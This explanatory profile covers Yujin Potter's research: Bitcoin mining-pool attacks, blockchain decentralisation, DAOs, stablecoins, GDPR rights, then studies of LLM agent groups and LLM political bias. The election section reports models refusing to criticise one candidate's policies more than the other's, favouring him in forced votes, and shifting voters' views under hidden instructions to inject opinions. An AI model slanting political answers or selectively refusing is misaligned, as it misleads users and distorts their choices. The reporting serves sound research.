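# Yujin Potter: from computer security at KAIST to AI research at UC Berkeley

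## Doctoral research at KAIST on sensors and cryptocurrencies

Yujin Potter, a computer scientist, studied computer security and the economics of cryptocurrencies at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). She then moved to the University of California, Berkeley, where she turned to the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). She earned both her B.S. and Ph.D. at KAIST, according to an undated biography from ACTION, a research institute at UC Santa Barbara. The biography doesn't give the years, her department, her thesis title or her adviser's name.

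Potter has published under two surnames, Potter and Kwon, and all her work from KAIST appeared under Kwon. *The Gap Between Data Rights Ideals and Reality* (Potter, Corren and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence on whether legal rights over personal data work in practice. dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, lists the same paper under Yujin Kwon, with the same four co-authors in the same order.

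Yongdae Kim co-wrote every paper that dblp lists for Potter between 2016 and 2020. He has been a professor of electrical engineering at KAIST since 2012, with a joint post in information security. He may therefore have been her doctoral supervisor, but neither his curriculum vitae nor her biography lists him as such.

Some of this early work concerned sensors, which tend to accept any physical signal that reaches them. *Sampling Race* (2016), led by Hocheol Shin, was about getting past a timing check meant to catch false signals; Kwon was fourth of five authors. *Illusion and Dazzle* (2017) dealt with optical attacks on lidar, the laser ranging sensor that many self-driving cars use to detect obstacles. She was third of four authors on that paper, after Shin and Dohyun Kim. *Tractor Beam* (2019) was about safely taking over consumer drones with false GPS signals, and she was second of seven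 authors, behind Juhwan Noh. She was usually the first author on the cryptocurrency papers, in which she looked for places where a system's own rules make cheating profitable.

### Proof of work and mining pools

Bitcoin records payments in a blockchain, a shared ledger that grows one block at a time. Under a rule called proof of work, computers compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block and collects a reward, which was 12.5 bitcoins in 2017. People who run these computers are called miners. A miner's computer tries different numbers in the block's header until putting the header twice through a scrambling function gives a result below a set target. There is no practical shortcut, so a miner with 1% of the total computing power wins about 1% of the blocks. The software adjusts the target about every two weeks so that a block appears every ten minutes on average, however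 much computing power miners use.

At those odds, a small miner can wait a very long time for any income. Many therefore join a mining pool, a group that combines computing power and shares the rewards. Members send the pool's manager partial proofs, which are attempts that meet an easier target than Bitcoin's. These proofs have no value in Bitcoin itself, but the manager uses their number to estimate how much work each member has done. Occasionally an attempt also meets the real target. The manager then publishes the block, collects the reward and divides it according to the proofs each member has sent.

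A member can exploit this way of paying by submitting partial proofs, throwing away full ones and still collecting a share of the rewards the others earn. Meni Rosenfeld described this attack, called block withholding, in 2011, and in 2014 a pool named Eligius lost 300 bitcoins to it. The manager caught the culprit, who had used only two accounts and had gone a suspiciously long time without submitting a full proof.

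### Fork after withholding

*Be Selfish and Avoid Dilemmas* (2017) describes a more profitable use for the withheld proof. Kwon wrote it with Dohyun Kim, Yunmok Son and Yongdae Kim of KAIST and Eugene Vasserman of Kansas State University, and they presented it at CCS, a leading conference on computer security.

The attacker splits its computing power in two. One part mines honestly on the attacker's own account. The other joins the target pool and sends in partial proofs like any member. When this infiltrating part finds a full proof, the attacker keeps it back and waits to see who finds the next block:

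- If the attacker's own honest mining turns up a block, the attacker publishes that one and discards the withheld proof.
- If an honest member of the pool finds a block, the attacker again discards the withheld proof and takes the usual share of the pool's reward.
- If a miner outside the pool announces a block, the attacker at once hands the withheld proof to the pool's manager, who publishes it. The network now has two blocks competing for the same place in the ledger, a fork, and only one can survive. When the pool's block wins, the pool collects the reward and the attacker draws a share.

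Plain withholding differs from the new attack only when an outside miner finds a block, and in that case it earns nothing. The new attack creates a fork, which gives the attacker a chance of a reward. If the fork fails, the attacker loses only a proof that a plain withholder would have thrown away, so the new attack pays at least as well.

Kwon and colleagues give the attacker's expected reward, as a share of all block rewards, as

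R = (1 − τ)α / (1 − τα) + [β / (1 − τα) + cτα(1 − α − β) / (1 − τα)] × τα / (β + τα)

Here α is the attacker's share of total computing power, β is the other pool members' share, τ is the fraction of the attacker's power placed in the pool, and c is the probability that the pool's block wins a fork. The term before the bracket is the attacker's income from honest mining. The bracketed term is the pool's income from its members' blocks and from forks it wins, and the factor after it is the attacker's share of that income. When c is zero, the formula gives the attacker's income from plain block withholding.

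Suppose an attacker has 20% of all mining power and a pool's other members have another 20%. The attacker puts a tenth of its power, 2% of the total, into the pool, and the pool's block wins half of all forks. Because the attacker withholds the blocks it finds with that 2%, the other 98% of mining power divides the ordinary rewards. The attacker's honest 18% earns 18/98, or 18.37%. The pool's other members earn 20/98, or 20.41%, for the pool, and the attacker receives about 1.9 percentage points of that because it appears to do one eleventh of the pool's work. Withholding alone therefore yields 20.22%, compared with 20% for honest mining. Forks add another 0.06 points. In 1.22% of rounds, the attacker is holding a proof when an outsider announces a block. The pool wins half of the resulting forks, and the attacker receives an eleventh of those rewards.

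| Share of all block rewards | Attacker | Pool's other members | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mining | 20.00% | 20.00% | 60.00% |
| Plain withholding | 20.22% | 18.55% | 61.22% |
| Fork after withholding | 20.28% | 19.11% | 60.61% |

The pool's honest members bear the loss in both attacks, but the forks let them recover some of it at the expense of miners outside the pool. A manager who notices that a member submitted a block late therefore still has a reason to publish it. Publishing the block limits the pool's loss but also raises the attacker's profit.

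An attacker who can choose the split gains more than in this example. With the same two sizes, and if the pool wins half of the forks, the attacker can earn at most 1.74% more than by honest mining, compared with 1.14% more for plain withholding. The maximum rises to 3.75% if the pool wins every fork. Kwon and colleagues got the same figures by simulating a billion rounds, which confirms the algebra but does not test the assumptions about the real network.

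Infiltrating several pools at once raises the gain. Using the approximate distribution of computing power in 2017, the team modelled an attack by F2Pool, which had 20%, on four open pools that together held 50%. Plain withholding would have increased F2Pool's income by 2.96%, and the new attack by up to 4.63%. The paper's headline figure of 56% is how much larger the second gain is than the first. The attack is profitable for an attacker of any size. The team estimated that selfish mining, an older attack that also relies on deliberate forks, needs at least 9% of all computing power, even with the best possible network connection.

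The most consequential result concerns two pools that infiltrate each other. Ittay Eyal had shown in 2015 that if both use plain withholding, both end up earning less at equilibrium, the state in which neither gains by changing strategy alone. He named this the miner's dilemma, and it gave pools a reason not to attack each other. Kwon and colleagues proved that the game with forks also has a single equilibrium, in which at least one pool attacks. If the infiltrators' blocks win every fork, the larger pool always earns more than it would by mining honestly, and the smaller one earns less. If those blocks win less often, the larger pool can still come out ahead, but over a narrower range of pool sizes. When F2Pool has 20% of mining power and BitFury has 10%, with the best network connection Kwon and colleagues thought possible, the dilemma disappears, and the prospect of mutual harm no longer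 deters F2Pool from attacking.

A real attack would be more complicated than this analysis. An attacker cannot know c in advance, although F2Pool would still gain up to 3.99% by planning as if it were zero. The target pool's manager could also notice an unusual number of forks and expel any member who submits late proofs. Kwon and colleagues answer that expulsion removes an account without identifying its owner, so an attacker with many accounts loses only one at a time. They also assume that nobody else is attacking and that accidental forks, then about 0.41% of blocks, can be ignored.

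One proposed defence is a two-stage puzzle that would keep members from telling full proofs from partial ones. It would stop both attacks, but it would also raise managers' costs and let a dishonest manager quietly waste members' work. A manager could instead pay a bonus to whoever finds the full proof. The team derived how large that bonus must be to make honest mining the better choice for any attacker with less than half of all power. In a pool with a fifth of the total power that could win at most half of its forks, the bonus would have to be 83% of the reward, which would bring back the irregular income that people join pools to escape. The team left finding a cheap and effective defence as an open problem. They predicted that large pools would use the attack but reported no case of one doing so.

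### Bitcoin against Bitcoin Cash

Miners can also weaken a cryptocurrency without breaking its rules. In August 2017, a dispute over how to process more transactions split Bitcoin in two. The new coin, Bitcoin Cash, allowed larger blocks but kept a compatible mining puzzle, so the same machines could mine either coin, and some mining pools let their members switch between them with a click. In *Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2019) studied how this freedom to switch would affect the cheaper coin. Kwon wrote the paper with Hyoungshick Kim of Sungkyunkwan University and Jinwoo Shin and Yongdae Kim of KAIST, for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

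What a mining machine earns depends on the price of the coin and the difficulty of its puzzle, which adjusts to computing power after a delay. When few miners work on Bitcoin Cash, its difficulty drops, and Bitcoin miners switch to it to collect easy blocks. Their arrival drives the difficulty back up, and they return to Bitcoin. Potter and her coauthors call this fickle mining. The loyal miners who stay then face a hard puzzle with little computing power until the next adjustment, which gives each of them a reason to start switching too.

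In the model, each miner chooses among mining only Bitcoin, mining only Bitcoin Cash and fickle mining. There may also be a faction that mines Bitcoin Cash regardless of profit, and the paper gives the company Bitmain as an example. The model has two kinds of equilibrium. In the first, the coins coexist and no miner switches between them. If one unit of Bitcoin Cash is worth k units of Bitcoin, k/(k + 1) of all computing power then goes to Bitcoin Cash, or about 23% at a price ratio of 0.3. In the second, only the faction still mines Bitcoin Cash, so a handful of miners control the coin. If there is no faction either, nobody mines Bitcoin Cash, and it collapses because its difficulty can fall only after somebody finds more blocks.

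If Bitcoin Cash loses all its loyal miners, the collapse can be permanent when fickle miners hold enough power. Suppose the price ratio is 0.3 and fickle miners hold 20% of all power. They come back whenever the difficulty falls and push it up to a level that matches their power, so a miner who settles on Bitcoin Cash earns 0.3/0.2, or 1.5 times the income from Bitcoin. Others have reason to follow, and the coin can recover. If fickle miners hold 40%, a miner who settles on Bitcoin Cash earns 0.3/0.4, or 0.75 times the income from Bitcoin, so nobody has reason to do it.

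Kwon and colleagues find coexistence only under a strong assumption, that each miner outside the faction has a vanishingly small share of the power. If those shares are small but not vanishingly so, the only equilibria in their theorem are ones where the faction alone stays loyal. They defend the assumption as a fair approximation, citing data on how power was distributed among real miners.

They then tracked the computing power of both coins from the split to December 2018. Until 13 November 2017, Bitcoin Cash behaved as in the bad equilibrium. Fickle miners came in waves, and during some of these the network produced 2,016 blocks in three days instead of the intended two weeks. Between waves, the network could have very few miners. At one point it had only five, two of whom held about 70% of the power. On 13 November, Bitcoin Cash's developers replaced the difficulty adjustment rule with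 one that resets the difficulty after every block, based on the previous 144 blocks. From then on the two coins stayed close to coexistence, although some miners in the pool ViaBTC were still switching in December. The episode supports the model's account of the waves, but it is weaker evidence that miners left to themselves would settle into coexistence, because the recovery came from a rule change outside the model's game.

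Potter and her coauthors were not sure that the calm would last. Fickle miners react at once only to changes in difficulty, but software can also track prices and move a machine to whichever coin currently pays best. Their model predicted that, as of December 2018, the loyal miners of Bitcoin Cash would leave if more than about 5% of the two coins' combined mining power used such software. Supporters of one coin could therefore deliberately weaken a rival by making automatic switching easy. The researchers also examined the "hash war" between Bitcoin ABC and Bitcoin SV, two competing successors of Bitcoin Cash, and found that the shifts in mining power agreed with their analysis.

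### Retaliation between pools and the Stellar network

Kwon returned to mining pools in *An Eye for an Eye* (2019), written with Hyoungshick Kim, Yung Yi and Yongdae Kim. The paper examines whether smaller pools can deter a large one by retaliating if mutual loss no longer does. In its main example, BTC.com, the largest pool in January 2019 with about 25% of all power, attacks four pools ranging from AntPool (15%) to Bixin (2%). Each victim responds by infiltrating BTC.com, using an amount of power that depends on the attack. BTC.com loses in all eight combinations of victim and attack, so even a pool less than a tenth of its size can remove the profit. Some of the losses are small, however. When BTC.com attacks with forks, it loses 1.89% against AntPool but only 0.004% against DPool, which held 3.5% of all power. To retaliate, a pool must also identify its attacker, which the 2017 paper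 had found to be hard.

Kwon also studied systems that don't use proof of work, both in part of a study with Dawn Song of Berkeley on whether open blockchains can be fully decentralised and in another 2019 paper, *Is Stellar As Secure As You Think?* In the Stellar paper, Minjeong Kim, Kwon and Yongdae Kim examined a payment network in which each participating computer, or node, chooses which others it trusts, and agreement spreads along those choices. Anyone may join, but a node has influence only if others trust it. The team found trust so concentrated that the failure of two nodes could bring down the whole network, according to *The security of the Coordicide* (2022), a later analysis of another network. Stellar's researchers confirmed the problem.

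In May 2019, a month after the paper came out, Stellar did stop. Too many new nodes had joined in a short time, two nodes crashed, and the rest of the network went down with them. An overload rather than an attack triggered the failure, but it spread in the way the team had described. Kim lists an essay by David Mazières on safety and liveness in the Stellar network among the responses to the paper. Mazières had written the 2015 description of Stellar's consensus protocol. To restart the network, its operators increased the number of validators, the nodes that confirm transactions, from two to three. Kim, Kwon and Kim held that this left the underlying problem unsolved.

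## From blockchain theory to a postdoctoral post at Berkeley

Besides studying Stellar, Potter examined whether any permissionless blockchain, one that anyone may help run without being admitted or identified, can spread power evenly. Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* that this was almost certainly impossible with the methods then known. Potter worked on the paper at KAIST with Minjeong Kim and Yongdae Kim. Their co-authors Jian Liu and Dawn Song were at Berkeley. The paper appeared in October 2019 at AFT, a conference on financial technology in Zurich.

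### What full decentralisation would require

The team judged a blockchain by how many independent participants run nodes and how evenly they share power. Power means computing power under proof of work and coins under proof of stake, which gives people who hold more coins more chances to add blocks. A participant's effective power is the total power of all the nodes they run, including power that others have handed over to them. The manager of a mining pool thus counts as one very powerful participant, while the pool's members count as having no power.

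A system is (m, ε, δ)-decentralised if at least m participants run nodes and

EP_max / EP_δ ≤ 1 + ε

Here EP_max is the effective power of the strongest participant and EP_δ that of the participant at the δ-th percentile. If ε is 9, the strongest participant may have ten times as much power as the one at the δ-th percentile. Full decentralisation means that m is sufficiently large and ε and δ are both zero, so everyone has the same power.

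Kwon and colleagues found four conditions that together bring a blockchain to this state with probability 1, whatever method it uses to agree on new blocks:

- At least m nodes earn a profit.
- Participants do not earn more by handing their power to others, if that would leave fewer than m of them running nodes.
- Participants at or above the δ-th percentile do not earn more by running several nodes than by running one.
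- The ratio between the strongest node and the one at the δ-th percentile eventually falls within the limit.

To meet the last condition, rewards have to favour small participants. One such rule makes a node's chance of adding a block proportional to the square root of its power. Suppose one participant has 100 units of power and 100 others have one unit each. The large participant gets 10/110 of the rewards, or about 9%, despite having half of the power. The others then grow faster relative to their size, which narrows the gap. But the large participant can pose as 100 people with one unit each and collect half of the rewards.

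The only way to prevent this is to make running several nodes cost one person more than it would cost several people to run one node each. The team calls this extra cost a Sybil cost. Charging a high price for every node or requiring a puzzle at registration doesn't help, because each extra node costs a rich participant no more than a first node costs a newcomer. A trusted organisation could check identities and impose the cost, but the blockchain would then depend on that organisation. The team knew of no permissionless blockchain that had solved this problem, and they left it open.

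If a designer lowered the rewards as the number of nodes grew, to discourage splitting, participants would gain by merging, which breaks the second condition. Kwon and colleagues proved that, without a Sybil cost, only one type of rule pays every node and gives nobody a reason to split or merge. Under that rule, a node's expected profit is proportional to its power. Everyone's power then grows at the same average rate, so gaps in power can close only by chance.

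The team calculated that if the weaker participant starts with a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power, and a single reward can add at most a tenth of the strongest one's initial power, the chance that they ever become equal by luck is less than about 1 in 100,000. Equality was even less likely in Bitcoin. In Slush, a Bitcoin mining pool, the median miner had less than a fifteen-thousandth of the largest miner's computing power, and one block reward could buy less than a thousandth of the largest miner's power.

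The team acknowledged that the paper's title is stronger than its theorem, which shows that full decentralisation without a Sybil cost is extremely unlikely but not strictly impossible. A permissionless blockchain could easily achieve it if people started with equal wealth and many of them took part. Some objected that the result is obvious, since mining power follows wealth. The team replied that rich people could stay rich and still use only a small part of their wealth to run the ledger. A good reward rule would make that their best choice, but the proof shows that no rule can do so reliably unless posing as many people is costly.

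### Who produced the blocks

Kwon and colleagues then examined the 100 largest cryptocurrencies as of September 2018. They analysed the reward rules of the main types and recorded which addresses had produced recent blocks in 68 of the coins. For proof of work and proof of stake, they used the last 10,000 blocks before 15 October 2018. They used 100,000 blocks for delegated proof of stake, in which coin holders elect a small group of block producers who take equal turns.

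| Coin | Rule | Addresses that produced blocks | Fewest addresses that produced half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Proof of work | 62 | 4 |
| Ethereum | Proof of work | 65 | 3 |
| Tezos | Proof of stake | 245 | 9 |
| Nxt | Proof of stake | 165 | 2 |
| EOS | Delegated proof of stake | 22 | 11 |
| Lisk | Delegated proof of stake | 101 | 51 |

One person can own several addresses, so control may be more concentrated than it appears from these counts. The elected systems look the most even, but they allow few producers, and some of those producers were not independent. On GXChain, two accounts had created all 21 producers. On Asch, 80 of the 87 active producers had similar names, joined in batches, received their first coins from shared addresses and later sent money to the same address at almost the same time. The team inferred that one person or organisation ran all 80.

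The block counts are consistent with the theory, but a snapshot can't test a claim about what happens given unlimited time. GXChain and Asch are better evidence because they show participants splitting themselves up as the model predicts. The model leaves out outside reasons for running a node, such as a related business. Nano paid no rewards for running one, yet 64 participants did so, at least 37 of them for such reasons. Even so, two participants held about 45% of the power.

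### The move to Dawn Song's group

The 2019 paper was an early collaboration between Potter and Song. They also co-wrote a 2021 working paper, *The Trilemma of Stablecoin*, with Jihee Kim and Yongdae Kim. Potter had joined Berkeley by April 2023, when her affiliation appeared on a paper about online organisations, but the exact date is unconfirmed. ACTION describes her as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley but doesn't give a start date or name her supervisor. Song co-wrote all three papers that dblp lists for Potter in 2023.

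Song is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science who has worked on the security of software, networks, blockchains and machine learning. She co-directs the university's Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (Berkeley RDI). The center's undated profile, *Prof. Dawn Song*, lists a MacArthur Fellowship and a Guggenheim Fellowship among her awards and describes her as the founder and chief executive of Oasis Labs.

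### Voting power in DAOs

The mining papers were about how someone could profit by exploiting a protocol. In 2023, Potter and her co-authors looked more at how people behave within institutions, markets and laws. One such institution is the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members govern it by votes recorded on a blockchain. In most DAOs, a member's voting power depends on how many of its tokens they hold.

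In *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues (2023) asked whether DAOs are as decentralised and autonomous as their name implies. Tanusree Sharma, Yang Wang, Andrew Miller and Henry Wang were at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, and Potter, Song and Kornrapat Pongmala were at Berkeley. The team chose ten DAOs, formed between 2019 and 2022, from more than 4,000. They interviewed eight or ten people individually (the paper gives both figures) and held two group sessions, mostly with founders and leaders.

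The team collected voting records and linked any two addresses that had voted the same way on a proposal. They then used an algorithm to sort the addresses into clusters and see whether large holders, known as whales, voted with everyone else or mainly with one another. In CompoundDAO, 32 of the 2,482 voting addresses belonged to whales. Small holders there tended to agree with non-profit organisations and vote differently from companies.

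Voting in CompoundDAO, AssangeDAO, BanklessDAO and KrauseHouse was polarised by token holdings. Voting was more even in Proof of Humanity, which gives each person one vote. Proof of Humanity also became more decentralised over time, while CompoundDAO, BitDAO and BanklessDAO became less so. This fits the 2019 result, because a DAO can enforce one vote per person only if it can tell people apart. Voting also looked fairly even in Meta Gamma Delta and MolochDAO, but their voting networks contained only 15 and 14 addresses, too few for the team to call them highly decentralised.

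Sharma and colleagues treat agreement between whales and small holders as a sign of decentralisation, but the interviews suggest that small holders may be copying the whales. One interviewee said that many people follow the first large votes without reading the proposal, and that fear of damaging one's reputation can discourage dissent. Another said that proposals often fall short of the required turnout without whales, so proposers lobby whales for votes.

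Some interviewees took autonomy to mean software that does the work of people, and others took it to mean freedom from outside control. The DAOs fell short of both standards. Most relied on outside services, and five of the ten voted on a separate platform, so a team still had to carry out the result.

### Why stablecoins lose their price

Potter returned to game theory for her next paper, with coin holders as the players. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to hold a fixed price, usually one US dollar. UST, one of the most popular, collapsed in May 2022. *What Drives the (In)stability of a Stablecoin?* (Kwon, Pongmala and colleagues, 2023) examines why some designs lose their fixed price more easily than others. Potter wrote it with Pongmala, Song and Christine Parlour of Berkeley, Arthur Gervais and Philipp Jovanovic of University College London, Kaihua Qin of Imperial College London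 and Ariah Klages-Mundt of Cornell.

In their model, someone who holds a stablecoin worth less than a dollar can sell it on the market, redeem it with the issuer or keep it. If redemption pays more than the market, holders redeem, fewer coins go on sale and the price recovers. Recovery therefore depends on what redemption is actually worth to the holder. If an issuer pays a dollar's worth of another cryptocurrency at the last price it recorded, but the payment is worth only 95 cents when it arrives, holders prefer to sell at any price above 95 cents. The stablecoin can then stay below a dollar even when the issuer has enough reserves to cover every coin.

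UST had a further problem, because its issuer paid in Luna, a cryptocurrency that it created on demand. Each redemption added Luna to the market and pushed down Luna's price, so the next redemption required even more Luna. Kwon and colleagues compared the main designs by asking when each has a single equilibrium at one dollar:

| What stands behind the coin | When the model guarantees the dollar price | When the price cannot hold |
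|---|---|---|
| Enough ordinary money for every coin | Always | Never |
| Ordinary money for only some coins | Never; it depends on what holders expect | Never |
| Reserves of other cryptocurrencies | In good economic conditions | In poor conditions |
| A cryptocurrency that the issuer creates | In good conditions, over a narrower range | In poor conditions, over a wider range |
| Loans with collateral worth more than the coins | Never; it depends on what holders expect | Only in worse conditions than for the two designs above |

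The last design usually lets only borrowers redeem coins, to recover their collateral. If borrowers expect others to redeem and push the price up, they have a reason to redeem early, while coins are cheap. If they expect few others to redeem, they wait and the price stays low.

To test the model, the team collected daily prices for 22 stablecoins from 13 May 2021 to 12 May 2022, and redemption records for 11 of them. Across 19 coins, those whose redemption value fell further below a dollar also tended to have larger price drops, with a correlation of about 0.72. But eight of the 19 were backed by ordinary money, and the team assumed their redemption value was exactly one dollar instead of measuring it. Seven of the 11 coins with redemption records showed both a significant correlation and a sign that earlier redemption values helped to predict the price. The team acknowledged that such tests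 can't establish cause.

UST is a more specific test of the model. Its price had no significant link to redemption value from October 2021 until 6 May 2022, when a savings scheme called Anchor was paying holders nearly 20% a year. This fits the model, in which a large enough reward for keeping a coin can make up for poor redemption. But such a reward is expensive to maintain. The link became strong once the team included the days of the collapse in the data.

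Even the safest design depends on access to its reserves. In March 2023, USDC fell below a dollar after a run on Silicon Valley Bank, which held a significant part of its reserves. DAI also fell because it relied partly on USDC. *Stablecoins* (2025), a later survey, covers seven studies that found varying degrees of instability in ordinary market conditions. One of them traced failures of Basis Cash and Ampleforth partly to traders' behaviour.

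### Whether data rights give people control

The data-rights review, Potter's third paper of 2023, extended her work into law. She wrote it with Ella Corren and Chris Hoofnagle of Berkeley's law school, Gonzalo Munilla Garrido of the Technical University of Munich, and Song. They asked whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people real control over the data that companies hold about them. Among other rights, the GDPR lets people see, delete and move that data.

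The team searched three databases, found 2,234 different articles and kept the 150 with direct evidence on these rights. They added 20 more academic papers and 31 public sources, such as news articles and regulators' websites. Computer scientists sorted the findings by theme and drafted 15 questions about users, companies and regulators, which the two legal scholars then refined. The method could show where studies disagreed but did not combine their results into a single statistical estimate.

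Potter and colleagues found that the rights help in some situations but have a limited effect overall. Before the law took effect, about 40% of people in one survey said they would definitely use the right to delete their data. One and two years later, only about 15% had done so. Companies often lacked knowledge or interest. When researchers emailed 448 app developers to say that their apps handled data rights incorrectly, 334 ignored the message.

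The review also brought Potter back to security. People who ask a company for their data have to prove who they are, and if the checks are weak, an impostor can use this privacy right to steal their information. In several studies, researchers posed as customers by using similar email addresses and succeeded in roughly 30% to 70% of attempts. Stricter checks can require an identity card, which gives the company more sensitive data. Blockchains pose another difficulty because their records are designed to be permanent, while the law gives people a right to erasure.

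Enforcement was also weak. Fines were usually small, and the studies found none for violating the right to avoid automated decisions. One report said that 98% of cases linked to Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, were unresolved. European authorities disputed this, and an official investigation found Ireland's practices appropriate but suggested improvements.

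The team recommended stricter enforcement, better training and a standard way to make requests. They also wanted automated tools to help companies comply and help regulators check compliance. They doubted that easier tools for users would be enough. In one study, 75% of participants found such a tool helpful, but only 37% said they would use it to exercise their rights.

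## First AI research: groups of language models and voters

None of Potter's three papers from 2023 was about AI, but in February 2024 she and Shiyang Lai of the University of Chicago released a study of how AI models behave in groups. ACTION's biography describes her as affiliated with ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a mentored research programme in AI safety, but doesn't name her mentor or cohort. The interests it lists include AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), game theory and blockchain, and especially safety where several AI systems interact. It also mentions a plan to move to the AI industry "this year". The page is undated, but its photograph's file path suggests February 2024.

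### Ten agents in conversation

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (Lai, Potter et al., 2024) examines what happens when copies of one LLM talk to each other without any roles or tasks. Lai and Potter contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Junsol Kim and James Evans of the University of Chicago and Richard Zhuang and Dawn Song of UC Berkeley for ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

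The team simulated a 30-round cocktail party with ten agents running on Anthropic's Claude 2.1. In each round, an agent could invite others to talk, accept or decline invitations, and leave a conversation. Over time, the agents talked to fewer partners. Pairs that had talked more than five times moved away from the group's average subject matter, while other pairs moved towards it. When the agents ran on Google's Gemini Pro, some began to mix languages and ended English sentences in Chinese.

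The researchers then tested whether this variety was useful. They gave the agents five sets of seven unrelated words and asked for a coherent sentence of at most 40 words from each set. A single agent met all the requirements 82% of the time, and pairs from the party about 94%. However, the agents in a pair could check each other's work, and the team didn't test pairs of agents that had skipped the party. Sentences from self-chosen pairs were not significantly more varied than those from the single agent. Only pairs that the researchers had matched from distant parts of the network produced clearly more varied sentences.

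The last experiment was a public goods game. Each of two players receives $100 and puts any part of it into a shared pot, which grows by 30% before the players split it equally. If both give everything, each ends up with $130. But a player gets back only 65 cents of each dollar they give, so a selfish player gives nothing. The researchers also added a malicious player that gave nothing, to see whether its behaviour would spread.

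| Average contribution | Agents with no earlier conversations | Party group A | Party group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game between two normal agents | $72.50 | $87.80 | $97 |
| An agent before meeting the malicious player | $72.50 | $100 | $100 |
| The same agent afterwards | $34 | $79.75 | $86.75 |

Among agents with no earlier conversations, contributions from players who had never met the malicious agent fell from $80 to $27 after a game with someone who had. In the party groups, this indirect contact had no effect.

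Lai and colleagues took the results as a sign that trust and social norms had formed. But the first two players in group B, who had never talked to each other, gave more than those in group A, who had talked often, so trust between particular partners can't be the whole explanation. The conversations were also almost entirely positive, and a long friendly transcript might make a model more generous towards anyone. The 20 repetitions of each game used a few agents from a single party, but the team got consistent results with Claude 3 Opus, a newer model.

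The team called on AI researchers and social scientists to work together to study such groups. They proposed that agents with stable norms might resist harmful agents and alert human overseers to them. They acknowledged that the opposite could happen if harmful agents became central to a group, or if tightly connected agents reinforced one another's false beliefs. People could also repeat an AI model's false claim online, where it might enter the next model's training data.

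### Which candidate the models favoured

Later in 2024, most of the same team turned from how models influence one another to how they influence people. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied the US presidential election while Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the presumptive nominees. They asked each of 18 LLMs to vote 100 times. Sixteen chose Biden every time, Gemini Pro 1.0 chose him 74 times, and Alpaca, a small model from Stanford, chose him 84 times. The prompt required a choice, but several models usually refused to make one until the researchers set the election in "a virtual world".

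A forced vote is weak evidence of how a model answers ordinary questions, so the team also asked the models about both candidates' policies on 45 topics and collected 48,600 answers. The models refused 36% of requests to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies and 17% of those about the negative effects of Trump's. Their answers were longer when they described Biden's successes or Trump's failures.

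This lean appears to grow during the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. The base version of Mixtral chose Biden 47 times out of 100, while the finished version always chose him. But Qwen's base version already chose him every time. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found a similar shift in three families of models. Most of the base versions gave survey answers near the political centre, and the finished versions gave answers close to those of voters who call themselves strong Democrats. Neither study identified which part of the training was responsible.

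### Conversations with voters

Potter's team recruited registered US voters through CloudResearch, an online survey platform, with quotas of 30% Republicans, 30% Democrats and 40% independents. After removing unreliable responses, they had 935 participants. Of these, 695 talked to Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, and 240 formed a control group.

Participants divided 100 points between Biden and Trump to show how far they leaned towards each. They explained their preference to the model, had five exchanges with it and divided the points again. The control group wrote about the candidates and their policies instead, because putting views into words might itself change those views.

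Anyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points counted as that candidate's voter:

| Voters who talked to a model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Biden | 317 | 333 |
| Trump | 312 | 301 |
| Neither | 66 | 61 |
| Biden's lead | 0.7% | 4.6% |

The lead grew by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.9 to 5.9 points based on Potter and colleagues' test statistic. The whole change comes from 36 people, 16 of whom moved from undecided to Biden. When the team also counted people with weak preferences as undecided, the lead still grew by more than three points.

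These figures compare the same people before and after a conversation and leave out the control group. The team also used the control group to estimate the effect on the average number of points given to Biden. Talking to Llama raised this average by 1.5 points, Claude by 1.7 and GPT-4 by 2.3, each with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. This comparison is better evidence that the conversations had an effect, but the effect is smaller than the headline suggests. Also, most of the control group took part on different days from the people who talked to a model.

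The models affected voters differently. About 19% of Trump's supporters became less favourable to him, while 15 of the 312 became more favourable, and some of those 15 complained that the AI was biased. Llama favoured Biden most strongly and had the largest effect on undecided voters but the smallest on Trump's supporters. Participants' ratings of both candidates rose, perhaps because the models had offered positive information about each, but Biden's rose more.

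The paper emphasises that nobody told the models to persuade voters, but its appendix shows that the instructions required them to include their "own subjective thoughts" on the two candidates' policies in every reply and to keep this instruction secret. The team wanted a lively discussion, but people who ask a chatbot a factual question may not receive an opinion. The researchers tried only one version of these instructions on voters.

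The experiment also can't show how anyone voted. Participants reported their preferences immediately after the conversation, months before the election, and Biden withdrew from the race on 21 July. Potter and colleagues acknowledged that the effect might fade, that campaign persuasion tends to weaken as an election approaches, and that people may answer differently when they know researchers are watching. They considered the effect larger than those in many studies of presidential campaigns, but cautioned that differences in method make the results hard to compare directly.

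### What later experiments found

Potter's results describe models from 2024. An experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues most directly tests the claim that a model can influence voters without trying to. They compared the political positions of 43 newer LLMs with those of US legislators, judges and voters, then used some of these models in an experiment with 1,523 people. Each participant considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a three-minute conversation with a model or to no conversation, then asked whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

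On average, people moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's side, but the effect depended on the model's instructions. Models told to argue for a side had an effect 10.6 points larger than models told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The second group had no detectable effect, with an estimate of −0.2 points. The confidence interval includes effects of a little over one point, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small influence from ordinary conversations.

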